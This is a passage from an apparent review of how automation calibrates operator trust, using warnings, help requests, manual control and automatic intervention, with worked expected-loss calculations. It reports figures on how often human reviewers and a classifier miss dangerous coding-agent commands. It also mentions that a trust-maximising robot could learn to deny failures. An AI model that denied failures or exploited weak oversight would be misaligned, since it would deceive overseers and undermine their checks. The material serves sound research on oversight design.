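In the first round, the system requested help when the classifier's confidence was below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold fell five points when a participant ignored a request and rose five when they stepped in without being asked. With the self-assessing classifier, the eight participants took over needlessly an average of 4.1 times per session, compared with 9.4 times with the other classifier. They also left fewer mistakes uncorrected (2.4 compared with 4.8). Team accuracy was 95% rather than 90%, and reported trust was about 34% higher.

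In a second round with another eight people, the self-assessing classifier used predicted trust to help decide when to ask for assistance. It again led to fewer errors of both kinds and better team performance, and trust was about 52% higher. The drop in both kinds of error shows that participants had better information about when to step in and were not simply relying on the classifier more or less.

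The study had only 16 participants, all of whom had experience with AI and worked as engineers or scientists at the company that ran it. The images were clear pictures of single objects, such as ships and horses, so people could easily label them correctly. In harder work, the operator may be no better than the automation at resolving doubtful cases. A system that is wrong about the task may also be wrong about whether it needs help. Warmsley and colleagues note that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially in unfamiliar situations.

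### How feedback fails

Operators may ignore feedback, as they did with the drone's reliability indicator. In the chatbot study by Ding and colleagues, a standard warning to check the output appeared on its own at 26 over-trust steps, and the user's trust score didn't change at 21 of them. The score depended mostly on whether users accepted the chatbot's answers, so they may have read the warning and still had good reason to accept. But the warning was the same sentence each time and didn't say what to check. Forsey-Smerek likewise found that people considered cues less useful when the cues appeared too often.

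The wrong kind of explanation can also increase overtrust. Ding and colleagues gave users extra explanation on four steps where their trust was already too high, without changing the answer. Trust rose further on three of them. Four steps are too few to establish a general effect, but the result fits the difference between supporting explanations, which give users reasons to believe an answer, and counter-explanations, which give them reasons to doubt it.

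Feedback also adds work. In the experiments with supporting explanations, each explanation made people wait 15 seconds. Ten of them would take two and a half minutes of a session that typically lasted about 15 minutes, although people would have spent some of that time thinking anyway. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations prevent people from blindly accepting wrong advice only if the explanations make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A long explanation of a complicated answer may make checking harder. One response, which Akash and colleagues have proposed for driving, is to adjust how much the system shows based on the operator's current trust and workload.

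Feedback can also arrive too late. The drone software inferred over-trust only after repeated poor choices, and Okamura and Yamada report that no cues appeared at the first three checkpoints of the storm. Manual inspection was far more accurate in the storm, so a participant who chose automatic inspection at all three would get about one fewer correct result on average. Such an error matters little when inspecting potholes but could be serious for a driver. Each cue also appeared only after the participant had selected automatic inspection, so it was more useful for the next decision than for the current one. These delays are one reason to compare warnings with automatic action.

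The hardest failure to notice is feedback that makes operators more cautious about all recommendations, whether correct or wrong. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, and a warning reduces both figures by 20 percentage points. If 900 of 1,000 recommendations are correct, the operator accepts 20 fewer wrong ones but rejects 180 more correct ones. The warning has then made things worse unless accepting a wrong recommendation does at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. An evaluation that measured only over-reliance would miss this, because over-reliance falls from 50% to 30%.

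*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes an experiment with a similar result. About 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated how many beans were in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. One group saw the ordinary advice. Each of the other groups saw it with a general disclaimer, with the words the model was less certain about highlighted, or with the final answer left for them to work out.

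On the logic questions, highlighting and unstated answers both helped people reject wrong advice. People also tended to follow correct advice less often, but the drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between accepting correct advice and accepting wrong advice. None of the three did so on the jar questions. People took considerably longer when they had to work out the answer.

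A general disclaimer may have helped here, when a similar warning did little in the chatbot study, because each person in this experiment received only four pieces of advice, while the chatbot sessions averaged about ten steps. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people get used to it.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that feedback should help people recognise when a system is reliable and when it is not, rather than raise or lower their trust on average. Testing whether feedback does this requires both cases where the automation is right and cases where it is wrong. Asking operators whether the feedback helped is not enough. In some conditions of Bo and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly.

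## How well does changing the automation's behaviour work?

Corrective action by the automation, such as automatic braking, takes effect whether or not the operator responds. In milder forms, the automation asks for help, works more cautiously or temporarily hands a task back to the operator. Researchers have used help requests and cautious behaviour mainly when operators trust the automation too little, and temporary manual control when operators have stopped checking it.

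### Asking the operator for help

In *Trust-Aware Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. Some picks were easy, and in the hard ones an obstacle stood between the arm and the object. For each pick, the robot either tried alone or asked the supervisor to move its arm with a joystick. If it tried alone, the supervisor could let it continue or interrupt and take over. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help and 0 when the supervisor interrupted, and lost 4 when the robot failed.

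In the first experiment, 39 students each supervised 71 picks, and the researchers used data from 33 of the students. The robot asked for help at random, on 10% of easy picks and 33% of hard ones. Working alone, it succeeded on 97% of easy picks and 75% of hard ones. The researchers fitted a model that treats trust as a hidden state, either high or low. Supervisors nearly always let the robot try an easy pick. They let it try a hard one 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. Under the experiment's scoring, letting the robot try is the better choice on average if it succeeds more than 57% of the time. It exceeded that rate even on hard picks, so interrupting it on those usually reflected under-trust.

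If the supervisor lets the robot try a hard pick, the team scores 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Multiplying this by the chance that the supervisor lets the robot try gives the value of trying alone.

| Robot's choice on a hard pick | Average score, high trust | Average score, low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Try alone | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| Ask for help | 1 | 1 |

The robot scores better if it asks when trust is low and tries alone when trust is high. The two choices score equally when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. Mangalindan and colleagues calculated the best policy over a long series of picks, accounting for how each choice affects later trust, and also got a threshold of about 0.73. The policy's gains therefore seem to come mainly from avoiding interruptions, and little from any trust that asking might build.

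The evidence that asking for assistance builds trust is weak. *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, a first study with nine people, suggested a large effect, but the estimate was smaller in a later, larger study.

| Event on a hard pick | Change in trust | Probability, 9 people | Probability, 33 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot asks for help | Low to high | 0.44 | 0.13 (± 0.17) |
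| Robot succeeds alone | Low to high | 1.00 | 0.64 (± 0.27) |
| Robot fails alone | High to low | 1.00 | 0.33 (± 0.07) |

The uncertainty around 0.13 is larger than the estimate, so the true effect of asking could be zero. Asking on easy picks had no estimated effect on trust.

In the second experiment, 20 new participants each worked with two versions of the robot, and the researchers used the data from 18. The trust-aware version asked for help on a hard pick when it estimated the probability that the participant's trust was high at 0.73 or lower. The baseline version never asked for help, regardless of trust. Over 40 picks, half of them hard, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the baseline, a statistically significant difference. Participants also reported more trust in the trust-aware robot (72 out of 100, compared with 66 for the baseline).

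The result is encouraging, but the gap is larger than the model predicts. Based on the first experiment's figures, a robot that never asks should average about 76 points, and no policy should average more than about 79. Chance may explain part of the difference, because a failed pick scores seven points less than a successful one. But the trust-aware policy also scored higher in another experiment, in which participants' pay depended on the score.

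The advantage of asking also depends on how the researchers scored interruptions. The team gets one point when the robot asks and none when the supervisor interrupts, although the supervisor collects the object in both cases. The researchers chose zero to discourage needless interruptions. If both outcomes scored one point, trying alone with a distrustful supervisor would average 1.11 points, and the team would score higher if the robot never asked. The policy suits work in which an interruption is worse than a request, for example because it stops the arm halfway through a movement.

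Under the original scoring, trust affects the best immediate choice only if the robot succeeds on between about 72% and 90% of hard picks. Below that range the robot should always ask, and above it the robot should always try. A robot that succeeds on half of hard picks loses an average of 0.5 points each time the supervisor lets it try one, so it should ask however much the supervisor trusts it. To protect an operator who trusts it too much, a robot therefore needs a good estimate of its own ability more than of the operator's trust.

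A robot could also start asking for confirmation after it makes errors, which it can sometimes detect without estimating the operator's trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to let a robot try again after one failure on construction-style tasks, but only 63% were after two. The researchers suggest that a robot should switch to checking its work or asking for confirmation after repeated errors.

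### Acting more cautiously when trust falls

A robot can also keep its task but change how it performs it. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, simulated a robot vehicle that drove between two points in a town and could vary its speed and its distance from obstacles. The software kept a trust score, which rose by up to one point when the operator let the vehicle complete a command and fell by up to one when the operator interrupted. The vehicle kept its current behaviour if the score reached +5. If it reached −5, the vehicle changed its speed or distance and the score reset.

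The researchers ran 500 trials with each of three simulated operators. One interrupted mainly when the vehicle was slow, another mainly when it hit something, and the third for either reason.

| Simulated operator's priority | Trials where the first behaviour was acceptable | Average number of behaviours tried | Most behaviours tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 64% | 20.3 | 126 |
| Safety | 76% | 2.8 | 19 |
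| Both | 47% | 27.0 | 126 |

The vehicle eventually found behaviour that suited each operator, but the search could be very slow. Rejecting a behaviour takes at least five interrupted commands, so trying 20 behaviours means nearly 100 interruptions. Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that a real operator would probably stop using the robot long before then.

Operators also don't always want caution. The vehicle never settled on a speed below 3.5 metres per second with the operator who valued speed. Slowing down after each interruption would have made that operator less satisfied. An interruption shows that something is wrong, but not what. The operator may even have changed their mind about where the vehicle should go.

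The simulated operators were simple rules about time and collisions, so the experiment shows that software can learn preferences, but not that people's trust would respond the same way. The method also assumes that the operator trusts the robot too little. Floyd and colleagues suggest that the robot could detect over-trust by occasionally behaving in a way that the operator should reject. If the operator doesn't interrupt, the robot would tell them that they trust it too much. This test resembles the deliberate failures in Chen and colleagues' simulation, and it would be hard to justify where bad behaviour could hurt someone.

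Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek at McGill University tested a similar idea with people. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes software that estimates a supervisor's trust from moment to moment and makes the robot's control more conservative when trust falls. Xu reports that it made teams more efficient in a user study with a simulated drone and a field trial with an electric vehicle. Efficiency included the robot's performance and the supervisor's workload and satisfaction.

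These experiments are better evidence than simulations of operators, but they address only part of the calibration problem. The robot responds to losses of trust, so it does not help a supervisor who trusts it too much from the start. An earlier paper on the project, *Towards Efficient Collaborations with Trust-Seeking Adaptive Robots*, describes future teams that are "maximally trusting and efficient", but those two aims conflict when the robot is unreliable.

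### Returning a task to manual control

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether operators check an automated task more carefully after doing it by hand for a while. In three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel themselves while automation monitored the engines. They also had to catch any engine faults the automation missed.

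For one group, the engine task returned to manual control for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. For another group, it did so only for participants who had been catching too few faults. In the control condition, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects early reports of this research, including detection rates for 18 people who were not pilots. During the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35% of the faults that the automation missed. Two of the groups could then get the task back to do by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards they caught about 62%. The control group caught roughly 30% in the first ten minutes after the others' manual period. In an earlier experiment, people who did the engine task entirely by hand caught more than 75%, so the manual period recovered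 much but not all of the loss.

The benefit faded over the rest of the experiment. In a follow-up study, a second manual period helped sustain it. Experienced pilots also detected more faults after a manual period, although they started from a higher level.

The fixed schedule worked about as well as the one based on each person's performance, and it needs no estimate of trust. It also doesn't require a count of the faults the operator has missed, as the performance-based schedule does. The researchers had that count because they had planted the faults, but in ordinary use a fault that both the automation and the operator miss may go unnoticed until it causes damage.

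The studies measured whether people caught faults, not how much they trusted the automation. So a manual period might reduce over-trust, or it might only refresh the operator's familiarity with the gauges. The distinction may not matter much for safety, since the purpose of checking is to catch faults, but it matters to a designer who wants to know whether the operator will also become more careful with other automated tasks.

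Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013) returned the monitoring task to manual control midway through an experiment with 60 participants and found no significant improvement in detection. Detection did differ between the original flight-simulation software and its newer version, so the effect may depend on details of the display. *Return to Manual Control After Monitoring Automated Systems* (Avril, Navarro and colleagues, 2020) gave some of its 80 students two manual periods in a 90-minute session. The manual periods affected how long people looked at the automated task, but looking time alone doesn't show whether people catch more faults. The original result is promising, but a designer should test it on their own task and display before relying on it.

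### What changing behaviour costs

On average, automation that changes during use does better than automation that doesn't. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies and found improvements of about 0.35 standard deviations in task performance, 0.30 in safety-related measures and 0.50 in workload. Reported trust also rose by about 0.40. However, the automation in these studies mostly adapted to events, workload or performance. Some studies let the operator make the change, and some used fully manual work as the comparison. The averages support adaptive automation in general, but they don't show that changing its behaviour in response to miscalibrated trust works equally well.

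The most direct drawback is lost efficiency. A robot that slows down takes longer, and one that asks for help gives up some picks that it would have completed alone. In the grocery task, where the robot fails a quarter of the time, asking for help when the supervisor's trust is high scores only 0.18 points less per hard pick than trying alone. If the robot succeeded on 95% of hard picks, the loss would be about 1.5 points, so unnecessary requests lose more points as the robot improves.

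Help requests and manual periods also give the operator more to do. The grocery supervisors took over every time the robot asked, but they had only one robot to watch. Someone who supervises several robots may have to leave one at a critical moment to help another. The score didn't include this extra work, since each request earned one point regardless of how long the supervisor took.

Frequent changes can harm performance even when the automation works perfectly. One of the experiments in Morrison's collection switched a tracking task between manual control and fully reliable automation 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes. In a preliminary analysis, performance got worse as the number of switches rose, even though a message warned participants before each computer-controlled switch. Performance appeared to suffer less when participants controlled the switching themselves. A trust estimate that repeatedly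 crosses the detector's threshold, as happened in the chatbot study, could cause the same problem.

The benefits of changing the automation's behaviour also depend on what triggers the change. Johnson found that the benefits were smaller and less consistent when automation responded to the operator's performance than when it responded to the operator's state, such as high workload. Some operators worried that the system would take over whenever they made a mistake. Operators may therefore feel punished if a system infers miscalibrated trust from a run of poor choices and changes its behaviour to correct it.

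Changing the automation's behaviour may also make the operator's understanding of it inaccurate. Suppose the grocery robot asks for help with a can behind an obstacle, and later tries an identical pick alone because its estimate of the supervisor's trust has changed. Its chance of success is still 75%, but the supervisor might reasonably conclude that the second pick is safer. A policy that depends on trust can therefore make it harder for the supervisor to learn when the robot is likely to fail. Johnson also describes studies in which unexpected changes left people unsure which mode the automation was in, or expecting it to handle a problem that they needed to handle themselves.

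Explaining the change to the operator may help. Floyd and Aha (2017) extended their adaptive robot to give a short reason for each change in behaviour, using records of earlier adaptations. In simulation, its explanations closely matched the operator's assessment of what had been wrong. Such explanations add feedback to the corrective action, so they also take some of the operator's attention.

The most serious danger is that the automation will adapt to an operator's mistaken distrust. In the model fitted to the grocery task, success on hard picks often restores low trust, but success on easy picks never does. The trust-aware robot doesn't try hard picks alone while it estimates that trust is low, so asking is the only way left to restore trust. Each request has a 13% chance of doing so, which means it would take about eight requests on average. If asking actually has no effect, the robot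 could keep asking indefinitely, and the supervisor would never see that it can do the job.

Giving way can also teach people to exploit the automation. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) compared three versions of a robot that had to merge into a lane used by a person. The version designed to preserve trust gave way and received the highest median trust rating, 5, but people learned to exploit it and left it less room to make progress. The version that prioritised influence merged more successfully but had a median rating of 2. The third version, which adapted between the two aims, merged about as well as the second and had a median rating of 3.

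Trust can rise or hold steady for reasons unrelated to performance. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* estimated that denying a failure was the most effective way for a robot to prevent a loss of trust. Denial is a message rather than a change in how the robot does its task, but a system that learned only to maximise trust could come to favour it. The operator would then keep trusting the system after failures that should make them reconsider.

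## How can the expected costs of a warning and an automatic action be compared?

An operator may ignore a warning, and an automatic action may interrupt work that was going well. A designer choosing between them needs to know how often each kind of failure happens and how much it costs. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task, which is to assign the task to whichever has the better expected value. Calculating this requires the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the machine miss failures and raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

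If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss for either one is

*p* × *m* × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × (cost of a false alarm),

where *p* is the probability of a failure, *m* is the probability of missing a real one, and *f* is the probability of responding when nothing is wrong. Suppose a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 20. (All the numbers in this and the later calculations are illustrative unless they come from a named study.) The person misses 20% of failures and responds needlessly in 0.5% of normal cases. The machine misses 5% and responds needlessly in 2%. If 1% of cases are failures, the expected loss is 2.10 for the person and 0.90 for the machine, so the machine should do the job. If only one case in 10,000 is a failure, the losses are 0.12 and 0.40, and the person should do it. The machine is just as accurate as before, but its false alarms now cost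 more than its extra detections save.

A warning doesn't fit this comparison neatly, because the machine detects the problem and the person has to respond.

### Late braking

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analysed a situation in which a driver hasn't braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. Software in the driver's car monitors the traffic. If it classifies the situation as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. It intervenes only if the driver appears not to be braking, with either a warning or automatic emergency braking.

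In their notation, quotation marks separate the software's conclusion from the truth:

- U means that the situation is unsafe and S that it is safe, while "U" means that the software classifies it as unsafe;
- A means that the driver is braking and NA that the driver is taking no action, while "NA" means that the software detects no action;
- P("U"|U) is the probability that the software recognises an unsafe situation;
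- P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it recognises the driver's inaction;
- P(driver acts|warning) is the probability that the driver brakes after a warning.

When the situation is unsafe and the driver isn't braking, a warning prevents the accident only if the software gets both judgements right and the driver then responds. If errors in the two judgements are independent, the probabilities multiply:

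P(warning prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts|warning).

Automatic braking doesn't need the driver's response, so the last factor disappears:

P(automatic braking prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA).

If the software recognises 96% of unsafe situations and 99% of cases in which the driver doesn't act, automatic braking prevents about 95% of these accidents. If drivers respond to 70% of warnings, the warning prevents about 67% of them.

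The equations assume that any response comes in time and works. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a case where this assumption failed. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted immediately to a ground-proximity warning, but they left the speed brakes extended from their earlier descent, and the plane crashed. Someone who counted only whether the pilots reacted would score the warning as a success. A fair comparison therefore requires P(driver acts|warning) to be the probability of an effective response, and the equation for automatic braking needs a similar factor if the brakes sometimes act too late.

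The same software triggers both interventions, so they are wrong equally often. When the situation is safe and the driver is not braking, the probability of a false intervention is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). A false warning is mostly an annoyance, though it may lead the driver to distrust later warnings, but false emergency braking could cause the car behind to hit the driver's car. If the driver is already braking and the software fails to notice, a warning may confuse them and automatic braking may feel slightly too strong. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this second error to be rare because a car can easily detect when its brake pedal is pressed.

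### A worked comparison

To combine accidents and false interventions, let *p* be the probability that the driver needs help, meaning that the situation is unsafe and the driver isn't responding. Let *h* be the hit rate, which is the product P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA), and let *f* be the false-alarm rate when no help is needed. Let *r* be the probability of an effective response to a warning. The expected losses are

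warning: *p*(1 − *hr*) × (accident loss) + (1 − *p*)*f* × (cost of a false warning);

automatic action: *p*(1 − *h*) × (accident loss) + (1 − *p*)*f* × (cost of a false action).

In this example, *p* = 0.01, *h* = 0.95, *f* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.7. An accident costs 1,000, a false warning costs 1 and a false action costs 20. A third option is to warn first and brake only if the driver doesn't respond. The example assumes that the driver cancels 80% of false braking during the warning, and that the later braking works either 90% or 80% of the time.

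| Response | Loss from accidents | Loss from false interventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.000 | 0 | 10.000 |
| Warning | 3.350 | 0.020 | 3.370 |
| Automatic braking | 0.500 | 0.396 | 0.896 |
| Warning, then braking that works 90% of the time | 0.785 | 0.099 | 0.884 |
| Warning, then braking that works 80% of the time | 1.070 | 0.099 | 1.169 |

Automatic braking does much better than a warning alone, even though about two-thirds of its interventions are false. It prevents more accidents, and each accident costs 50 times as much as a false brake. In general, acting is better than warning if

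*p* × *h* × (1 − *r*) × (accident loss) > (1 − *p*) × *f* × (extra cost of a false action).

The left side is 2.85 and the right side is 0.38, so fairly large errors in the inputs would not change the result. If only one input changes, the warning becomes the better choice when drivers respond to more than about 96% of warnings, when a false brake costs more than about 145, or when drivers need help in fewer than about one situation in 750.

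The choice between braking at once and warning first is much closer. Warning first is better only if the later braking works at least 90% of the time, so a designer would have to measure the cost of the delay fairly accurately. Warning first has a clearer advantage when false braking has a high cost. If each false brake costs 100, the loss from braking at once rises to 2.48, compared with 1.20 or 1.49 for warning first, depending on how often the later braking works.

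Waiting for more information before either warning the driver or braking also affects the two responses differently. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the software would make fewer false alarms, but the driver would have less time to respond to a warning. Suppose the wait halves *f* to 0.01 and reduces *r* to 0.5. The loss from warnings then rises from 3.37 to 5.26, while the loss from automatic braking falls from 0.90 to 0.70 if there is still enough room to stop.

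### Where trust enters

Trust affects the comparison mainly through *p* and *r*. An operator who trusts the automation too much is less likely to act without being prompted, which raises *p*. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes two such accidents. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 were investigating a landing-gear light and didn't notice that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude. The aircraft descended into the Everglades. About two decades later, the crew of an Airbus A300 apparently believed the automation was controlling their speed when it had disengaged. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed they had set, and stalled.

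If over-trust doubles *p* to 0.02, the loss from warnings rises to 6.72 and the loss from automatic braking rises to 1.39. The advantage of automatic braking over warnings more than doubles, from about 2.5 to 5.3.

Distrust of warnings lowers *r*. If drivers respond to only half of the warnings, the loss from warnings rises to 5.27, while the loss from automatic braking stays at 0.90. False alarms are one cause of this distrust. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes two effects of unreliable alerts: false alarms make people less likely to comply when an alert sounds, and misses make them less willing to rely on the system when it is silent. A designer therefore can't adjust *h*, *f* and *r* separately. If a more sensitive detector raises *h* to 0.99 but also raises *f* to 0.10, and the extra false alarms reduce *r* from 0.7 to 0.6, the loss from warnings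 increases from 3.37 to 4.16, even though the software misses fewer dangerous situations.

Permission prompts for AI agents are a real example of a low response rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to proceed. In Anthropic's comparison of manual review with an automatic classifier, according to the developer website Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes inattentive approval to fatigue from repeated clicking, so the testers may have missed more commands without trusting the agent more.

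*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) found that the time drivers took to correct a steering failure depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally busy they were. These failures came without a warning, so the finding applies most directly to *p*, but a busy driver may well respond more slowly to a warning too. A single average for *p* or *r* can therefore be wrong for a particular driver at a particular moment.

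A better estimate of trust is useful only if it could change the decision. In the worked example, automatic braking is better for any driver who responds to fewer than 96% of warnings, so the system should brake whether a driver responds to 60% or 90% of them. If drivers need help in one situation in 500, this threshold falls to about 80%, and the system should brake for the driver who responds to 60% of warnings but warn the one who responds to 90%.

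### Choosing as the situation changes

A system can choose its response case by case. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility. This produced two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

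The costs from the braking example give similar thresholds. Let *q* be the probability that the driver needs help, given everything the software has observed. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 1,000*q*. A warning has an expected cost of 300*q* + (1 − *q*), because drivers fail to respond to 30% of warnings. Braking has an expected cost of 20(1 − *q*) if it always works. The software should do nothing when *q* is below about 0.14%, warn between 0.14% and 6%, and brake above 6%. If the driver distrusts warnings and responds to only half of them, the upper threshold drops to about 3.7%, so the software should brake on weaker evidence.

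The thresholds also depend on the user's circumstances. Horvitz notes that the threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then more harmful. LookOut let users set both thresholds.

During takeoff, the better choice between warning the pilot and acting automatically can change within seconds. If an engine fails below a speed called V1, the crew should abort, and above V1 they should continue. They have only a second or two to recognise the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to stop. Inagaki modelled this decision with a sensor that can give false alerts and a pilot who can misunderstand the situation or hesitate. Far below V1, expected loss is lowest if the pilot decides. Close to V1, it is lowest if the computer decides, provided the pilot might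 hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances. The model also suggests that a pilot who always makes the decision needs a display that reads "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", because an engine failure requires opposite actions below and above V1.

When an alert is very accurate, a warning can leave the operator with authority but no useful decision to make. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. If the operator also thinks it is empty, the probability that they are right is 0.99997. The expected cost of checking is then about 750 shekels, while the expected cost of starting the cleaning is less than one, even though cleaning a container that still holds milk would cost 5,040. Following the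 alert is still cheaper on average when the operator suspects that it is false. An operator who always follows the alert has no influence on the result, so the model assigns them no responsibility for it. An automatic action would produce the same result sooner.

### Blocking an operator's action

The late-braking equations cover a driver who has failed to act. Inagaki and Sheridan separately consider a driver who is about to do something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The software can warn the driver, or it can resist the manoeuvre in one of two ways. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it. Soft protection makes the wheel stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by turning it with more force.

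Here A means that the driver is about to change lanes, and "A" means that the software detects this. When the manoeuvre is unsafe, the probabilities of preventing an accident are

hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U);

soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up|soft protection);

warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up|warning).

Hard protection prevents the most accidents, for the same reason that automatic braking does. A warning, soft protection and hard protection all have the same probability of interfering with a safe lane change, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), but the consequences differ more than they do for braking. A warning annoys the driver, soft protection requires extra effort, and hard protection prevents the driver from making a proper manoeuvre.

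When hard protection wrongly blocks a lane change, the driver may only have to wait for another gap, but a driver who was avoiding an obstacle may crash. If drivers give up 90% of unsafe manoeuvres when soft protection stiffens the wheel, the earlier figures for *p*, *h*, *f* and accident loss give an average accident cost of 0.50 with hard protection and 1.45 with soft protection. Hard protection is therefore better unless a wrongful block costs about 48 more than a stiff wheel. If one in 20 wrongly blocked drivers was avoiding an obstacle and crashes because of the block, a wrongful block costs at least 50 on average, which is enough to make soft protection better.

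Detecting the driver's action is also harder in this case. The software has to infer that the driver intends to change lanes before the wheel turns, perhaps from more frequent glances at the mirror, so it will sometimes be wrong. A warning would then annoy the driver, while a silent block might go unnoticed because a driver who isn't trying to turn never feels the resistance.

Soft protection works only if the driver can take control by pushing harder. In the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which Inagaki describes, the pilot had accidentally commanded the autopilot to climb instead of landing. The pilot then tried to descend without correctly cancelling that command. As the pilot pushed harder, the autopilot applied more control in the opposite direction. A designer who lets the operator override the automation also has to make sure that the automation stops resisting.

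Comparing expected losses leaves out how drivers feel about being overruled. In driving-simulator experiments, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai found that drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes.

### What an average hides

Two options can have the same average loss but very different worst outcomes. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) describes a range of risk measures, from the average loss, for a decision-maker who is neutral about risk, to the worst possible outcome, for one who is extremely averse to it. The worst outcome does little to distinguish the options in the braking example, because each sometimes fails to prevent an accident costing 1,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between these extremes. It is the average loss in a chosen share of cases with the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The Basel Committee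 on Banking Supervision adopted it for market risk in 2014.

Suppose drivers need help in only one situation in 1,000, and the other figures stay the same. The table includes two versions of automatic braking with the same average cost per false brake. In one, every false brake costs 20. In the other, one in 50 causes a crash costing 1,000 and the rest cost nothing.

| Response | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 0.1% of situations |
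|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.35 | 336 |
| Automatic braking, every false brake costs 20 | 0.45 | 69 |
| Automatic braking, one false brake in 50 causes a crash | 0.45 | 450 |

The warning has the lowest average loss in both comparisons. A designer who cares most about severe losses should prefer automatic braking if false braking is only inconvenient, but the warning if false braking sometimes causes crashes. Using a single loss of 20 for every false action hides this difference.

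Severe losses are also the hardest to estimate. In the first version of automatic braking above, an accident happens in one situation in 20,000, so a designer would need about 200,000 situations to observe ten accidents. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents, whose test runs seldom reach the states that lead to the worst outcomes. Designers can instead extrapolate from less severe failures, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked. The operator's response is also uncertain. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends that reports present any risk figure that assumes a single success rate for human review as conditional on that assumption.

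Even common errors can be hard to measure. In the comparison that Hyrax reports, Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test on software-operations tasks, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. In that test, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different tasks. But a team that took its hit rate from the first test could greatly overestimate how much automatic blocking would protect it in software operations like those in the second.

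The driver's and the software's errors may also be correlated, because a hazard that is hard for the driver to see may be hard for the car's sensors to detect. If the software recognises 95% of all unsafe situations but only 80% of those the driver has missed, *h* should be 0.80. In the original example, the loss from automatic braking then rises from 0.90 to 2.40, and the loss from warnings from 3.37 to 4.42. Automatic braking is still better, but it offers much less protection than the overall hit rate would lead one to expect. Correlation also affects the best alarm setting. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a mathematical analysis of an operator and an alarm that receive partly correlated information, found that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best setting for the two together.

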